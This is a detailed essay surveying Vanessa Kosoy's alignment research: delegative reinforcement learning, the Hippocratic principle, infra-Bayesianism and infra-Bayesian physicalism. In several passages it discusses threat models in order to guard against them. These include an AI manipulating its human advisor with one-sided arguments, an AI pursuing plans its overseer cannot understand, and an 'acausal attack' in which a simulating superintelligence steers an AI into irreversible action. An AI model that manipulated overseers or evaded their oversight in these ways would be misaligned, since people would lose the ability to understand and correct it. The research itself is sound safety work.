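The agent doesn't need to delegate often, because it learns from each delegation. It typically delegates when plausible hypotheses give different predictions about the advisor. Under some, with a combined weight of at least η, the advisor takes the action in question with probability above ε, while under others, also with a combined weight of at least η, the advisor never takes it. Watching the advisor therefore yields information of order ηε on average. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε), however long the agent runs.

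Kosoy discounts future rewards by a factor γ per round, which means that the agent effectively plans about h = 1/(1 − γ) rounds ahead. Her main theorem bounds the average regret over the hypotheses by a sum of four terms. They cover the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the lasting cost of mistakes that are not fatal, the reward lost by following a wrong hypothesis, and the cost of delegating. If the designer makes η shrink as h^(−1/4) and T grow as h^(1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. For a sufficiently long horizon, it follows that under every hypothesis on the list

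normalized regret < C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · h^(−1/4),

where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions and t measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. With high probability, the number of delegations is at most of order h^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the lost share of reward falls to a tenth and the scale of delegation rises tenfold, which is little compared with all the extra rounds.

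Kosoy's agent does more than copy its advisor. When every action is harmless, even an advisor who chooses at random counts as sane. An agent that always delegated to that advisor would get no more reward than the advisor does, but Kosoy's agent still finds the best action.

The bound has other weaknesses. If the list of hypotheses is a hundred times longer, the bound becomes more than a thousand times larger, and the horizon would have to grow more than a trillionfold to compensate. Kosoy thought that other bounds were certainly possible, for instance in terms of the number of states and actions, and left them for later. The designer must also fix the horizon in advance. Most importantly, the true combination of world and advisor has to be on the finite list, so the theorem deals with traps but does not solve the problem of nonrealizability.

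### When only the advisor knows the reward

The agent in the 2019 paper knows the reward for each state. Kosoy had started with a harder problem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), where the agent knows neither the environment nor the reward, while the advisor knows both. The agent can learn what is good only from what the advisor tends to do, so the advisor's sanity is not enough. Roughly, the probability that the advisor takes an action must fall exponentially with the value lost by taking it, at a rate set by a parameter β, and β must grow faster than h^(2/3).

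Kosoy gave an example with three actions, of which one is fatal, one is useless and one earns a reward of 1. With a horizon h of a million rounds, an advisor that only just meets the theorem's requirements is about one percent more likely to choose the good action than the useless one, but takes the fatal action with a probability of around e^(−10,000). On its own, this advisor would earn about half the attainable reward. The agent delegates to it on the order of h^(2/3) times, then repeats whichever action the advisor chose most often. As the horizon grows, the agent's share of the attainable reward approaches one.

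The exponent comes from balancing two losses. The agent acts alone when it expects to lose less than h^(−1/3)/β by doing so, and these losses total at most about h^(2/3)/β over h rounds. It also delegates about h^(2/3) times and loses about 1/β each time. Both totals vanish only if β grows faster than h^(2/3).

The 2017 theorem allows for corruption, such as someone hijacking the advisor's data channel or manipulating the advisor, after which the advisor's behaviour is meaningless. But it requires the advisor to avoid corruption as strenuously as if the agent would do its worst from then on, which Kosoy conceded was unrealistic. She also admitted that no human knows the true environment, so a corollary replaces the advisor's knowledge with beliefs. If those beliefs are well calibrated according to the agent's prior, the agent will eventually do about as well as any policy could, judged by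 the advisor's beliefs. The agent may still fail in the real world, but the advisor could not have expected to do better by building something else.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (October 2017) made the reward visible to the agent, which removed the need to assume that the advisor's most likely action was the best one. The 2019 paper follows this version, which has a more believable advisor but no longer addresses how an AI could learn what people want.

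Learning By Teaching, the protocol from the 2018 outline in which the human also learns from the AI, was supposed to recover that ability and extend it to tasks the human cannot do unaided. Kosoy sketched it without a theorem. A year later she pointed out a gap in its defence against manipulation. The AI is limited to advice that a human advisor might give, but it could still present every argument for one side and none for the other. She proposed a fix, also only as a sketch, which assumes that people judge nearly optimally after hearing a debate in which at least one side gives the best advice. A single AI would have this assumption built into its prior, and no actual debate would take place.

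### Plans the advisor does not understand

Jessica Taylor objected to the 2018 outline with the example of an advisor who inherits a half-finished nuclear reactor. Her objection applies directly to the 2019 theorem, which requires the advisor to be sane in every state, including states that only a cleverer agent would bring about. Part of the problem is that people act on their thoughts as well as on what they see. An AI could simulate the advisor's reasoning and do exactly what the advisor would have done, while the real advisor had no idea what the plan was. In principle one could reconstruct the reasoning from the record of actions, but the computation would be intractable.

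Kosoy replied by pointing to the diary, which her model treats as part of the environment. Before acting on a complicated plan, the AI would have to explain it in the diary, in terms the advisor could have written.

Another researcher tested the idea with a hypothetical AI that wants to maximize paperclips. It builds a self-replicating robot that turns matter into paperclips, and the advisor does not recognize what the robot is. Kosoy answered that an advisor would not build a strange device without understanding it, so the AI could not either. This answer relies heavily on the advisor's caution. She also admitted that the diary is vulnerable to the same one-sided arguments as Learning By Teaching.

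The same researcher asked whether DRL was any safer than having a person review all of the AI's actions, or just took less human effort. Kosoy said that the existing version was more or less such a review with less human effort. She had in mind a softer version that would limit how far the AI's policy could differ from the advisor's, so that the AI would act as the advisor does on a very good day.

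Developers of language models already use a constraint of this general kind. *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (2025) shows that keeping an advanced agent close to a trusted policy does not reliably control the agent if that policy is itself a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do. The result concerns a less strict measure of closeness than the one Kosoy was considering, but her AI would also have to learn its model of the advisor.

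### The Hippocratic principle and the move away from delegation

In 2018 Kosoy also relied on delegation to expose hostile hypotheses such as the Mu simulation. This also requires an advisor who can be trusted at the critical moment. In March 2021 she proposed the Hippocratic principle, which requires less of the human. Under this principle, an AI should not make the expected outcome, judged by the user's own beliefs, worse than if the user carried on alone.

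In the formal version, the AI considers each possible universe and calculates how much worse the user would fare with its help than without it, counting zero where its help does no harm. The average of these shortfalls must stay below a small bound, so gains in one universe do not offset harm in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the AI would raise the value of the outcome by 0.2 in one and lower it by 0.1 in the other. Its help would improve the outcome by 0.05 on average, but the average shortfall would also be 0.05, so the AI could not act under a bound of 0.01.

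*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* explains why DRL falls short of this standard when the advisor is fallible. If the advisor plays Russian roulette once and survives, a DRL agent may conclude that the game is safe and enter the advisor in more rounds. In Kosoy's protocol for satisfying the principle, the user keeps reporting how likely they are to succeed or fail by various times if they continue without the AI. Suppose the user correctly puts the risk of disaster in the next hour at one percent. The AI draws five courses of action from its model of what the user might do in that hour, and picks the one it expects to lead to the most hopeful report. This multiplies the risk by at most five. The AI goes ahead only if the expected improvement outweighs the added risk, and repeats the process an hour later.

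Kosoy uses short steps because people often expect to fail at a hard task eventually, but seldom expect to fail within the next hour. If the AI instead selected whole plans by whether the user reported success at the end, most of those reports might be false and come from a manipulated user.

The protocol's user no longer has to avoid every trap but must still be able to tell how close the traps are. A commenter on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* objected that well-calibrated estimates of success are still a lot to ask of people. Another critic pointed out that chess programs win partly with moves that humans consider bad. Kosoy accepted that her protocol would play better than its user but worse than an unconstrained program, and so might lose to an unaligned competitor.

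By 2023 delegation was no longer at the centre of her plans for alignment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attributes changes in the agenda to new results and research directions, and describes the change in priorities as slight. It proposes physicalist superimitation (PSI), an alignment protocol in which the AI finds its user among the computations in the universe, infers the user's values and pursues them.

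Kosoy comes closer to giving a reason in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, her running thread of notes. She writes that MIRI's strategists wanted an AI that was superhuman only in narrow domains because they assumed it would be easier to align. She thinks a full superintelligence is easier to align, through PSI or something similar. If she is right, delegation has less to offer, because it makes the AI safe by keeping its behavior close to what a human might do. The link to delegation is an inference, since her remark is about MIRI's strategy and does not mention delegation.

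Traps remained an open problem, and the 2023 restatement adds a computational difficulty. If an environment may contain traps, even approximating the policy that is best on average is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known. This holds even with only a few deterministic hypotheses.

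## Infra-Bayesianism, 2020 to 2022: a theory of learning with incomplete models

Delegation helped with traps, but its theorems still required the true world to be on the agent's list of hypotheses. Kosoy had meanwhile been posting notes on incomplete models, which do without that assumption. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, thought the notes deserved a short write-up in one place. According to their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the existing theory broke down when they worked through the details, and Kosoy then found a more general mathematical object that included her earlier ideas as special cases. The short post became five months of joint work on a theory they called infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy supplied almost all the ideas and theorems, while Appel filled in the sketched proofs and wrote everything up.

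The introduction came out in late August 2020. *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which contains the core mathematics, and *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*, which applies it to agents, are both dated 27 August. *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* followed, then *Inframeasures and Domain Theory* on 28 March 2021 and *The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs* on 6 April 2021. The sequence, *Infra-Bayesianism*, also includes *Infra-Miscellanea*, *Infra-Topology*, a set of exercises and fifteen posts of proofs. The sequence is hard to read, and its authors now send beginners to a newer introduction.

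### Judging a policy by what it guarantees

Kosoy had already written down the basic rule in her 2018 outline. A hypothesis Φ is a convex set of environments, which means that if it contains two environments, it also contains every random mixture of them. The value of a policy π under Φ is

V(π) = min over μ in Φ of E[U | π, μ],

the lowest expected utility that the policy could have in any environment μ that the hypothesis allows. The agent chooses the policy with the highest V, a rule known as maximin. Its uncertainty about which environment in Φ is the true one is "Knightian", after the economist Frank Knight, because the agent has no probabilities for it.

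Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere from 0.4 to 0.7. A bet on heads pays 1 if the coin lands heads, a bet on tails pays 1 if it lands tails, and a losing bet pays nothing. The bet on heads is worth at least 0.4 on average and the bet on tails at least 0.3, so the agent prefers a sure payment of 0.45 to either. But it can do better by tossing a separate, fair coin to choose between the bets. If the first coin's chance of heads is p, this earns p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 on average, whatever p is.

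A Bayesian would assign heads a single probability, say 0.55, and bet on it. Randomizing never helps a Bayesian, because a random choice between two bets is worth the average of their values. Here the two guarantees average 0.35, but choosing at random guarantees 0.5, because no value of p is bad for both bets.

The guarantee of 0.5 depends on the agent's own coin being secure. If the chance of heads could depend on how the agent's coin landed, the guarantee would fall to 0.35. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore use only deterministic policies and treat any random device as part of the environment. A hypothesis then has to specify how far the agent can trust the device.

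Filan asked Kosoy why the agent doesn't just put a prior over all the distributions in the set. She replied with the example of a sequence of bits in which only every second bit follows a rule. Averaging the distributions gives a single distribution, she said, which makes definite predictions about the other bits too. An agent can compute only with fairly simple distributions, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the whole world is simple. Kosoy called this a false and dogmatic belief. A set of distributions avoids it by leaving the other bits unspecified.

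The same idea might justify the small finite models that learning theorists like to use. There is no reason to think the physical world has finitely many states, but an agent could divide an infinite world into finitely many cells and assume that an opponent picks the exact state within each cell. Kosoy pointed out in 2018 that the resulting finite game is an incomplete model of the infinite world, so it can be true even though it is crude.

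### Updating without breaking the plan

Under the 2018 rule, an agent chooses a complete policy in advance. A learning agent also needs a way to revise its beliefs as it goes along, and its later choices should agree with the policy it chose at the start, a property called dynamic consistency. Updating each distribution in the set separately by Bayes' rule, the obvious method, can make the agent abandon that policy.

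Diffractor and Vanessa demonstrate the problem with two environments. In both, a fair coin lands, the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails", and a reward follows. In the environment COPY, the reward is 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, the reward after tails is 0.5 whatever the agent says. After heads, it is 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". A reader suggested changing that last reward from 0 to 0.1, which makes the problem starker. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in. With the reader's change, the two most relevant policies have these expected rewards:

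| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent plans to say "tails" whatever happens, but then the coin lands heads. Heads had probability one half in both environments, so updating them separately does not favour either. Saying "heads" now earns 1 in COPY and 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS, which guarantees 0.1. Saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS, which guarantees only 0. The agent therefore says "heads" and breaks its plan.

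The plan was a hedge. By saying "tails" after heads, the agent loses a reward in COPY, but this loss was acceptable because the agent would have done well in COPY if the coin had landed tails. An agent that updates each distribution separately stops counting the reward from the branch that didn't happen, so it no longer has a reason to hedge.

The remedy is to attach two numbers to each distribution, a weight and a constant. The weight is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has observed. The constant is the expected reward from the branches that did not occur. After heads, both environments have a weight of 0.5. The constant is 0.5 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS, since the agent would have said "tails" after seeing tails. Saying "heads" is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.3 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and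 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The weights matter more when the environments disagree about how likely the observation was. If one gave it a probability of 0.5 and another only 0.01, the agent's next choice can affect its overall prospects by up to 0.5 in the first environment but by at most 0.01 in the second. Using weights without constants would be harmful, because no choice could be worth more than 0.01 in the second environment, so that environment would almost always be the worst case and would determine what the agent does. The constant prevents this by accounting for how well the agent would have done there if it had observed something else.

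*Belief Functions And Decision Theory* proves that this repair works in general. An agent that prefers one continuation to another after updating would also have preferred it at the start. Updating a prior over several hypotheses also works much as it does in Bayes' theorem.

The drawback of this repair is that the constants depend on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in situations that never arose. Two Bayesians with the same prior and evidence, by contrast, have the same beliefs even if they want different things. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* acknowledges that real agents do not know their whole policy and treats the rule as a theoretical standard.

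Some readers also doubted that an agent should defer to its earlier self, since the later self knows more. Kosoy replied that regret bounds measure an agent's performance from the standpoint of its prior, so an algorithm meant to satisfy them should stay consistent with that standpoint. This gives a learning theorist good reason to want such consistency, but it is less persuasive as a general account of rationality. Kosoy accepted that an earlier self may sometimes have reason to trust its later self's judgment over its own.

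### Infradistributions

An infradistribution is the object that plays the role of a probability distribution in this theory. In general it is a set of triples, each made up of a distribution μ, a weight λ and a constant b. If f assigns a payoff between 0 and 1 to every outcome, the infradistribution gives f the value

E(f) = min over (μ, λ, b) in the set of (λ · E_μ[f] + b).

The set must be closed and convex. A payoff that is always 0 must have the value 0, and a payoff that is always 1 must have the value 1. The set must also contain every point that can be added without changing the value of any payoff, so that two different sets never represent the same beliefs. In the simplest case, which Kosoy calls "crisp", every weight is 1 and every constant is 0, and the infradistribution amounts to a closed convex set of ordinary distributions. The coin with a chance of heads from 0.4 to 0.7 is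 an example.

The central theorem of the basic theory is a duality, which means that one can describe the same object in two ways. Consider a bet on the coin that pays x on heads and y on tails. The worst case is always at one end of the interval, so the value of the bet is

E(x, y) = min(0.4x + 0.6y, 0.7x + 0.3y).

With an ordinary distribution this function would be linear. Here it is concave, which means that the value of an average of two bets is at least the average of their values. This is why the random choice between heads and tails did so well. Infradistributions correspond exactly to the functions of this kind that are concave, never decrease when a payoff increases, and satisfy the conditions on 0 and 1 and a continuity condition. One can therefore work directly with a rule for valuing payoffs instead of with sets. Kosoy told Filan that she finds this version more elegant, and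 that economists use such functions to describe risk aversion.

The duality raises the question of what an infradistribution means. A crisp one represents the claim that the true distribution is in the set. A commenter asked what fact about the world could determine the weights and constants in the general case. Kosoy suggested reading a general infradistribution as a fuzzy property, which a distribution can have to a greater or lesser degree. She had sketched such models in 2018, giving each environment a degree of fit between 0 and 1 and a bonus of one minus that degree, so that a badly fitting environment was rarely the worst case. This shows that constants can have a sensible meaning, but it does not determine which ones a designer should choose.

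The "probability" of an observation depends on what the agent would get if the observation did not occur. The agent uses this number to rescale its beliefs after an update. The number is the value of getting 1 if the observation occurs minus the value of getting 0 if it occurs, with the payoff otherwise held fixed. For heads, it is 0.4 if the agent gets nothing on tails, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 if the agent gets 1 on tails. The numbers for heads and tails also do not add up to one, since they are 0.4 and 0.3 when the agent gets nothing on the other outcome.

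### Laws, and a predictor in the environment

An agent's observations depend on its actions, so its hypotheses must take its policy into account. An infra-Bayesian law assigns to each policy an infradistribution over the histories that might result. The sequence calls this a "belief function", an awkward name because the term already had another meaning in Dempster-Shafer theory, an older approach to uncertain evidence (Denœux 2018, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*). Kosoy and Appel later renamed it a "law".

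Laws avoid a redundancy in sets of environments, since different sets can give the same law. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions and sees one of two outcomes, and its hypothesis contains one environment that always gives the first outcome and another that always gives the second. Adding a third environment, in which the outcome matches the action, changes the set but not the law, because each outcome was already possible after each action.

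Laws can also describe an environment that reacts to the agent's whole policy. In Newcomb's problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will leave the visible $1,000 behind. If the hypothesis allows Omega to make any prediction, correct or not, the agent takes both boxes, because taking only the second could leave it with nothing, while taking both guarantees at least $1,000.

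Kosoy and Appel supply the missing information with what they call the Nirvana trick. They add a rule that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever acts against Omega's prediction. An infinite reward is never the worst case, so the minimum is now over correct predictions only. What remains is a simple law:

- The policy of taking one box leads to a full box and $1,000,000.
- The policy of taking both leads to an empty box and $1,000.

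The agent takes one box. It does not need to expect to ever receive the infinite reward, and because Omega is never wrong, nothing the agent sees will contradict the rule.

The trick looks like a hack, and Kosoy admitted to Filan that she had introduced it as one. By March 2021 she had a better justification. If a hypothesis completely rules out an event, the set of distributions describing what happens after that event is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention. The infinite reward therefore means that a wrong prediction is impossible.

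The trick does not work for every predictor. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and Omega fills the large one only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave the small one behind. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both, it leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees a full box and cannot prove Omega wrong. The difficulty disappears if Omega has any chance of making a mistake about whether to fill the box. Kosoy and Appel call a hypothesis pseudocausal if, roughly, nothing in it depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. Laws can also represent the perfect transparent predictor, but only if one writes them down directly or allows infinitely small probabilities.

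A more general theorem covers any environment that depends on the agent's policy, as long as changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. For example, it allows Omega to fill the box on the condition that the agent will take one box for the next hundred rounds, but not on the condition that the agent will do so forever. For any suitable set of such environments, there is a law with the same best policies.

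This connects the theory to updateless decision theory, an idea from researchers around MIRI that an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before observing anything. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays $1,000,000, but only to an agent that would have paid on heads. An agent willing to pay gains $499,950 on average. But an agent that updates on heads in the usual way refuses, because paying can no longer bring it anything.

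Kosoy told Filan that nobody had fully formalized updateless decision theory before infra-Bayesianism. The theorem largely supports her, since the law exactly reproduces the updateless choice when there is a single environment and gives a worst-case version of it when there are several. But *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* calls this treatment of the puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it gives the agent the correct hypothesis from the start. In 2018, Kosoy had hoped that an agent would learn such things from experience.

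### Older work on imprecise probability

Economists and statisticians had studied sets of probability distributions for decades under the name imprecise probability. Kosoy told Filan that she had not read much of this literature when she had her idea and had probably heard of it only vaguely. Some of the foundations of infra-Bayesianism are therefore rediscoveries.

The best-known precedent is *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. They proved that an agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms acts as if it judged every option by its lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of probability distributions. One axiom requires an agent that is indifferent between two gambles to find a random mixture of them at least as good as either. This is the same concavity that made the random choice attractive in the coin example. Schmeidler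 also published a related model in 1989, which *Decision Making with Belief Functions* cites as a famous way to combine vague information with ordinary probabilities. In *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), Gilboa and Schmeidler considered update rules that hold fixed what the agent would have received if the observed event had not happened. The constant in an infradistribution serves much the same purpose.

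Kosoy herself had started with a different rule, Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which she used in *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage*, an early post on incomplete models. Under this rule, the agent compares its result in each environment with the best result possible there and makes the largest shortfall as small as it can. In the coin example, the bet on heads falls short by at most 0.2, while the sure payment of 0.45 falls short by up to 0.25, so an agent using Savage's rule takes the bet and one using maximin takes the payment. Kosoy later noted that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the utility function. The reduction adds a constant to the agent's result in each environment, and this constant is larger where the best possible result is lower.

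According to Kosoy, the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism is its application of imprecise probability to reinforcement learning. Imprecise probability mostly concerns how to make choices given a set of probability distributions. Kosoy and Appel ask whether an agent that starts with many such sets can learn which of them describe its world. They also extended these sets to infradistributions. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalize the sets used in imprecise probability, which in turn generalize single distributions.

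### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Like a Bayesian agent, an infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over hypotheses, but each hypothesis is a law. The agent works out what a policy guarantees under each hypothesis, then averages these guarantees, weighted by its prior. It assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

This partly answers an objection from several readers. It seemed to them that an agent planning for the worst case would do nothing but prepare for disaster, since a meteor might strike at any moment. Suppose the agent gives 95% weight to a hypothesis that describes a gambling game accurately and 5% to one under which anything can happen. Every policy has a worst-case score of zero under the second hypothesis, so that hypothesis lowers every policy's overall score by the same proportion, and the agent plays the game as if the hypothesis did not exist.

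The answer does not cover pessimistic hypotheses under which disaster follows unless the agent performs one particular series of actions, because these do affect its choice. Appel granted that the agent's behaviour then depends on fine details of its prior, as AIXI's does. The theory therefore does not eliminate the "Bayesian paranoia" that Kosoy attributed to AIXI-like agents in 2018.

In this setting, the regret of a policy under a hypothesis is the difference between the best guarantee any policy has under that hypothesis and the guarantee this policy has. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if policies can be chosen so that regret under every hypothesis shrinks to zero as the agent's planning horizon grows. *Belief Functions And Decision Theory* proves that if a collection is learnable, an agent that makes the best choices according to a prior over it will learn it. If one of the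 hypotheses describes a property the real world has, such an agent with a long enough planning horizon will do at least about as well as someone who knew of that property could guarantee.

The 2018 outline had called for this kind of result. It extends what Kosoy proved in 2017 for forecasters to agents that act, but it covers only collections that are learnable to begin with. Traps make a collection unlearnable, so the result does not help with the two buttons, where the first press is final. Kosoy wrote that infra-Bayesianism is, to a first approximation, independent of the problem of traps.

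It was also unclear which collections are learnable. Appel gave the example of an agent that must predict coin tosses. If an adversary picks the coin's bias once at the start, the agent can learn the bias by counting heads and tails. But if the adversary can choose a new bias before every toss, past tosses give no information about future ones, and no strategy helps. Appel called the general question of which hypotheses allow an agent to learn good behaviour a "big unstudied problem".

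Kosoy and Appel also proved that every undominated policy is the best choice under some infradistribution. A policy is undominated if no other policy does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. To construct the infradistribution, they score each rival policy by its worst result relative to the chosen policy across all states. The theorem shows that the framework does not exclude any reasonable policy, but for the same reason it cannot show that the framework gives good advice. Kosoy and Appel left a stronger version, about whole rankings of policies, as a conjecture.

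Kosoy's two tests from 2018 were puzzles like Newcomb's and games between agents. Infra-Bayesian agents did well on the puzzles, provided that they already had the right hypothesis. For games between infra-Bayesian agents, Kosoy could point by March 2021 to optimal play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. She called this result trivial, because an agent that plans for the worst case already imagines itself in such a game. For other games, she had only a conjecture that she believed was provable.

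The largest gap was in regret bounds. Learnability means that regret eventually vanishes, but it doesn't specify how soon, and an agent that takes too long to learn is useless. Kosoy told Filan that she and Appel had rates of convergence for some toy settings and wanted them for more interesting ones. Kosoy's master's thesis later provided such bounds, which she regards as evidence that the approach is viable. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) developed a more general theory for hypotheses that are convex sets.

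The sequence also gave no efficient algorithm. Its agent has to find the worst case under every hypothesis for every policy it considers, which is feasible only for very small problems. Kosoy hoped that logic would help. The intersection of two convex sets of distributions works like "and", and the smallest convex set that contains both works like "or". One could use this logic to build complicated hypotheses from simple ones, and algorithms might then exploit their structure. Reasoning in ordinary logic is often intractable, and she thought that the new logic might be easier under some assumptions, but she had not proved anything about it.

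## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and a new alignment proposal, 2021 to 2022

Like AIXI, the agents in the infra-Bayesianism sequence still describe the world in terms of their own actions and observations. Kosoy calls this Cartesian privilege. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) tried to do without it, partly because a hostile intelligence could exploit it.

### Why an observer-centred agent is easy to fool

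Physicists judge a theory's simplicity by its equations, which describe particles or fields. A robot sees pixels, so a hypothesis about what it will see also needs a bridge rule that locates its camera in the universe and translates the physics there into pixels. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics do, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight under the Solomonoff prior.

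This has some strange effects. In an April 2022 interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AIXI-like agent's camera. Because "all pixels are black" is a short description, the agent takes seriously the idea that a constant of nature changes whenever its pixels go black. A physicist would find this absurd, because the camera does not appear in the laws of physics. The agent also starts out considering itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, since the two bridge rules are about equally long. And because it takes its own existence for granted, it cannot count the fact that evolution explains its existence as evidence for evolution.

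The most serious effect is the acausal attack, a sharper version of Christiano's example. A hostile superintelligence, Mu, simulates the surroundings of an AI, Kappa. Kappa's observations fit both Earth and the simulation, so which one it considers more likely depends on its prior. Mu can arrange the simulation so that its output is easy to locate, which shortens the bridge rule. If this saves 100 bits and the two hypotheses are otherwise equally complex, Kappa will think the simulation is about 10³⁰ times as likely as Earth, and Mu can steer Kappa into doing something irreversible.

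Mu does not have to exist for this to work, because Kappa only has to work out that minds like Mu are likely and what they would want. Kosoy proposed the name "metacosmology" for the study of such questions, including what universes simple laws produce and what the minds in them value. A superintelligent AI's knowledge of metacosmology determines how far potential simulators can influence it. Designers could in principle use the same knowledge to build an "atheist prior" that excludes simulations, but Kosoy thinks this might be very difficult.

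Kosoy had conceded in 2018 that consulting an advisor might not protect an AI from a simulation that started out overwhelmingly more probable than Earth, and short bridge rules give Mu a way to create one. The delegating agent in her 2019 theorem drops very improbable hypotheses, so the Earth hypothesis, which starts here with a probability of 10⁻³⁰, would be among the first it dropped.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* argues that the bits needed to describe a bridge rule can matter even if there are few of them. A Solomonoff predictor catches up with any simple rival after a limited number of mistakes, but practical algorithms may learn far more slowly. For example, an agent that has to guess a password of n binary digits needs on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, although the password adds only n bits to the description of its world. A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't help much if one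 of them is irreversible.

### A universe with one lamp

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint infra-Bayesian belief about the state of the physical universe and the outputs of a fixed list of programs. Φ is the finite set of possible physical states. Γ is the set of all possible assignments of outputs to the programs, most of which are mathematically wrong. The agent needs beliefs about Γ because it cannot compute every program's output. The hypothesis does not refer to the agent's camera.

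In a simple example, the universe contains only a lamp, and the list of programs contains only P, which outputs 0 or 1. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the lamp is on when P outputs 1 and off when P outputs 0, it makes sense to say that the universe is running P, because anyone could read P's output from the lamp. If the lamp is on regardless of P's output, nothing physical depends on P, and there is no reason to think that P is running.

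The bridge transform formalizes this intuition by attaching to each possibility a set α of the outputs of P that are consistent with the physical facts. P is running with output 1 if α is {1}, and is not running if α is {0, 1}. The transform tests each possibility by changing P's output to any other member of α and checking whether the hypothesis still allows the result.

One possibility is that P outputs 1, is not running, and the lamp is on. Changing P's output to 0 leaves the lamp on. If the lamp copies P, the hypothesis rules out this combination and the possibility fails the test, but if the lamp is always on, the possibility passes. The possibility that P is running passes with either lamp, because α then has no other member to switch to.

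The test also works for probabilistic worlds. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if P outputs 1 and with probability 0.3 if P outputs 0. A lamp would have the same probabilities if it copied P's output 60% of the time and otherwise came on three times out of four, regardless of P's output. The two cases share a probability of 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". P can fail to be running only within this shared part, so the probability that it is not running is at most 0.4. Kosoy and Appel prove that, for one program with two outputs, the highest possible probability that it is not running is 1 − d, where d is the largest difference between the probabilities of any physical event under the two outputs. Here d is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

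The construction would not work with ordinary probabilities. If the agent gave each output a probability of exactly one half, changing every 1 to 0 would raise the probability of 0 to one, which the hypothesis does not allow. The test would then fail for any lamp, and P would always count as running. In a comment on the article, Kosoy explained informally that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, the answer is always yes. The question is meaningful only for someone who is truly uncertain about the program's result.

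*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* justifies its definition of "running a program" mostly by the transform's mathematical properties. For instance, a more detailed description of the physical world can reveal more computations but never fewer. These properties are theorems, but whether they capture what people mean by a computation taking place is a philosophical judgment.

### How the agent finds itself and what it values

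A physicalist agent knows its own source code, and the list of programs includes that code with every possible history of actions and observations as input. Given a hypothesis, the agent looks for places where the universe runs the agent's code. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see the inputs the code receives there. A universe that never runs the code has no influence on the agent's choices, and one with so many copies that everything happens whatever the agent decides has very little. Theories that predict the agent's existence, such as evolution, therefore gain influence, as they should.

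The agent must also decide which runs of its code it is responsible for. Updateless decision theory would make it responsible for all of them, including copies started with false memories. But an agent cannot learn if it cannot trust its memory, so Kosoy and Appel count a history as real only if the universe also runs the code on every earlier stage of that history. They describe this rule as tentative.

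Values are also defined over computations. Defining them over physical states would be awkward because each hypothesis has its own set of states. An agent that wants paperclips may find that its best theory of the world describes quantum fields and has no term for paperclips, a problem known as an ontological crisis. In the new theory, the agent's loss (the quantity it tries to keep low) depends only on what programs output and which of those facts the universe computes, and these have the same form under every hypothesis. To define a diamond maximizer, a designer picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. A history full of diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. Kosoy and Appel think human values are not very different, with a "theory of people" in our brains taking the place of the theory of physics. They did not know how to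 handle theories in which the physics is random.

They also checked that the theory gives familiar answers in familiar cases. They proved that if the world is divided into an agent and an environment, and the environment depends only on the agent's actual actions, a selfish physicalist agent gives each policy the same value as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent would. The theorem does not cover puzzles like Newcomb's. If Omega predicts the agent by simulating it, a selfish physicalist agent counts the simulated experience as one of its own.

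### The monotonicity principle

In the lamp universe, the possibility that P is running always passes the test. The bridge transform can show that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because a closer look at the world might always reveal some small feature that depends on P. But their agent plans for the worst case, so the property also restricts what the agent can value.

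The table below illustrates the restriction with an agent that loses 10 points depending on whether P runs. The agent wants P to run in the second column and wants P not to run in the last two.

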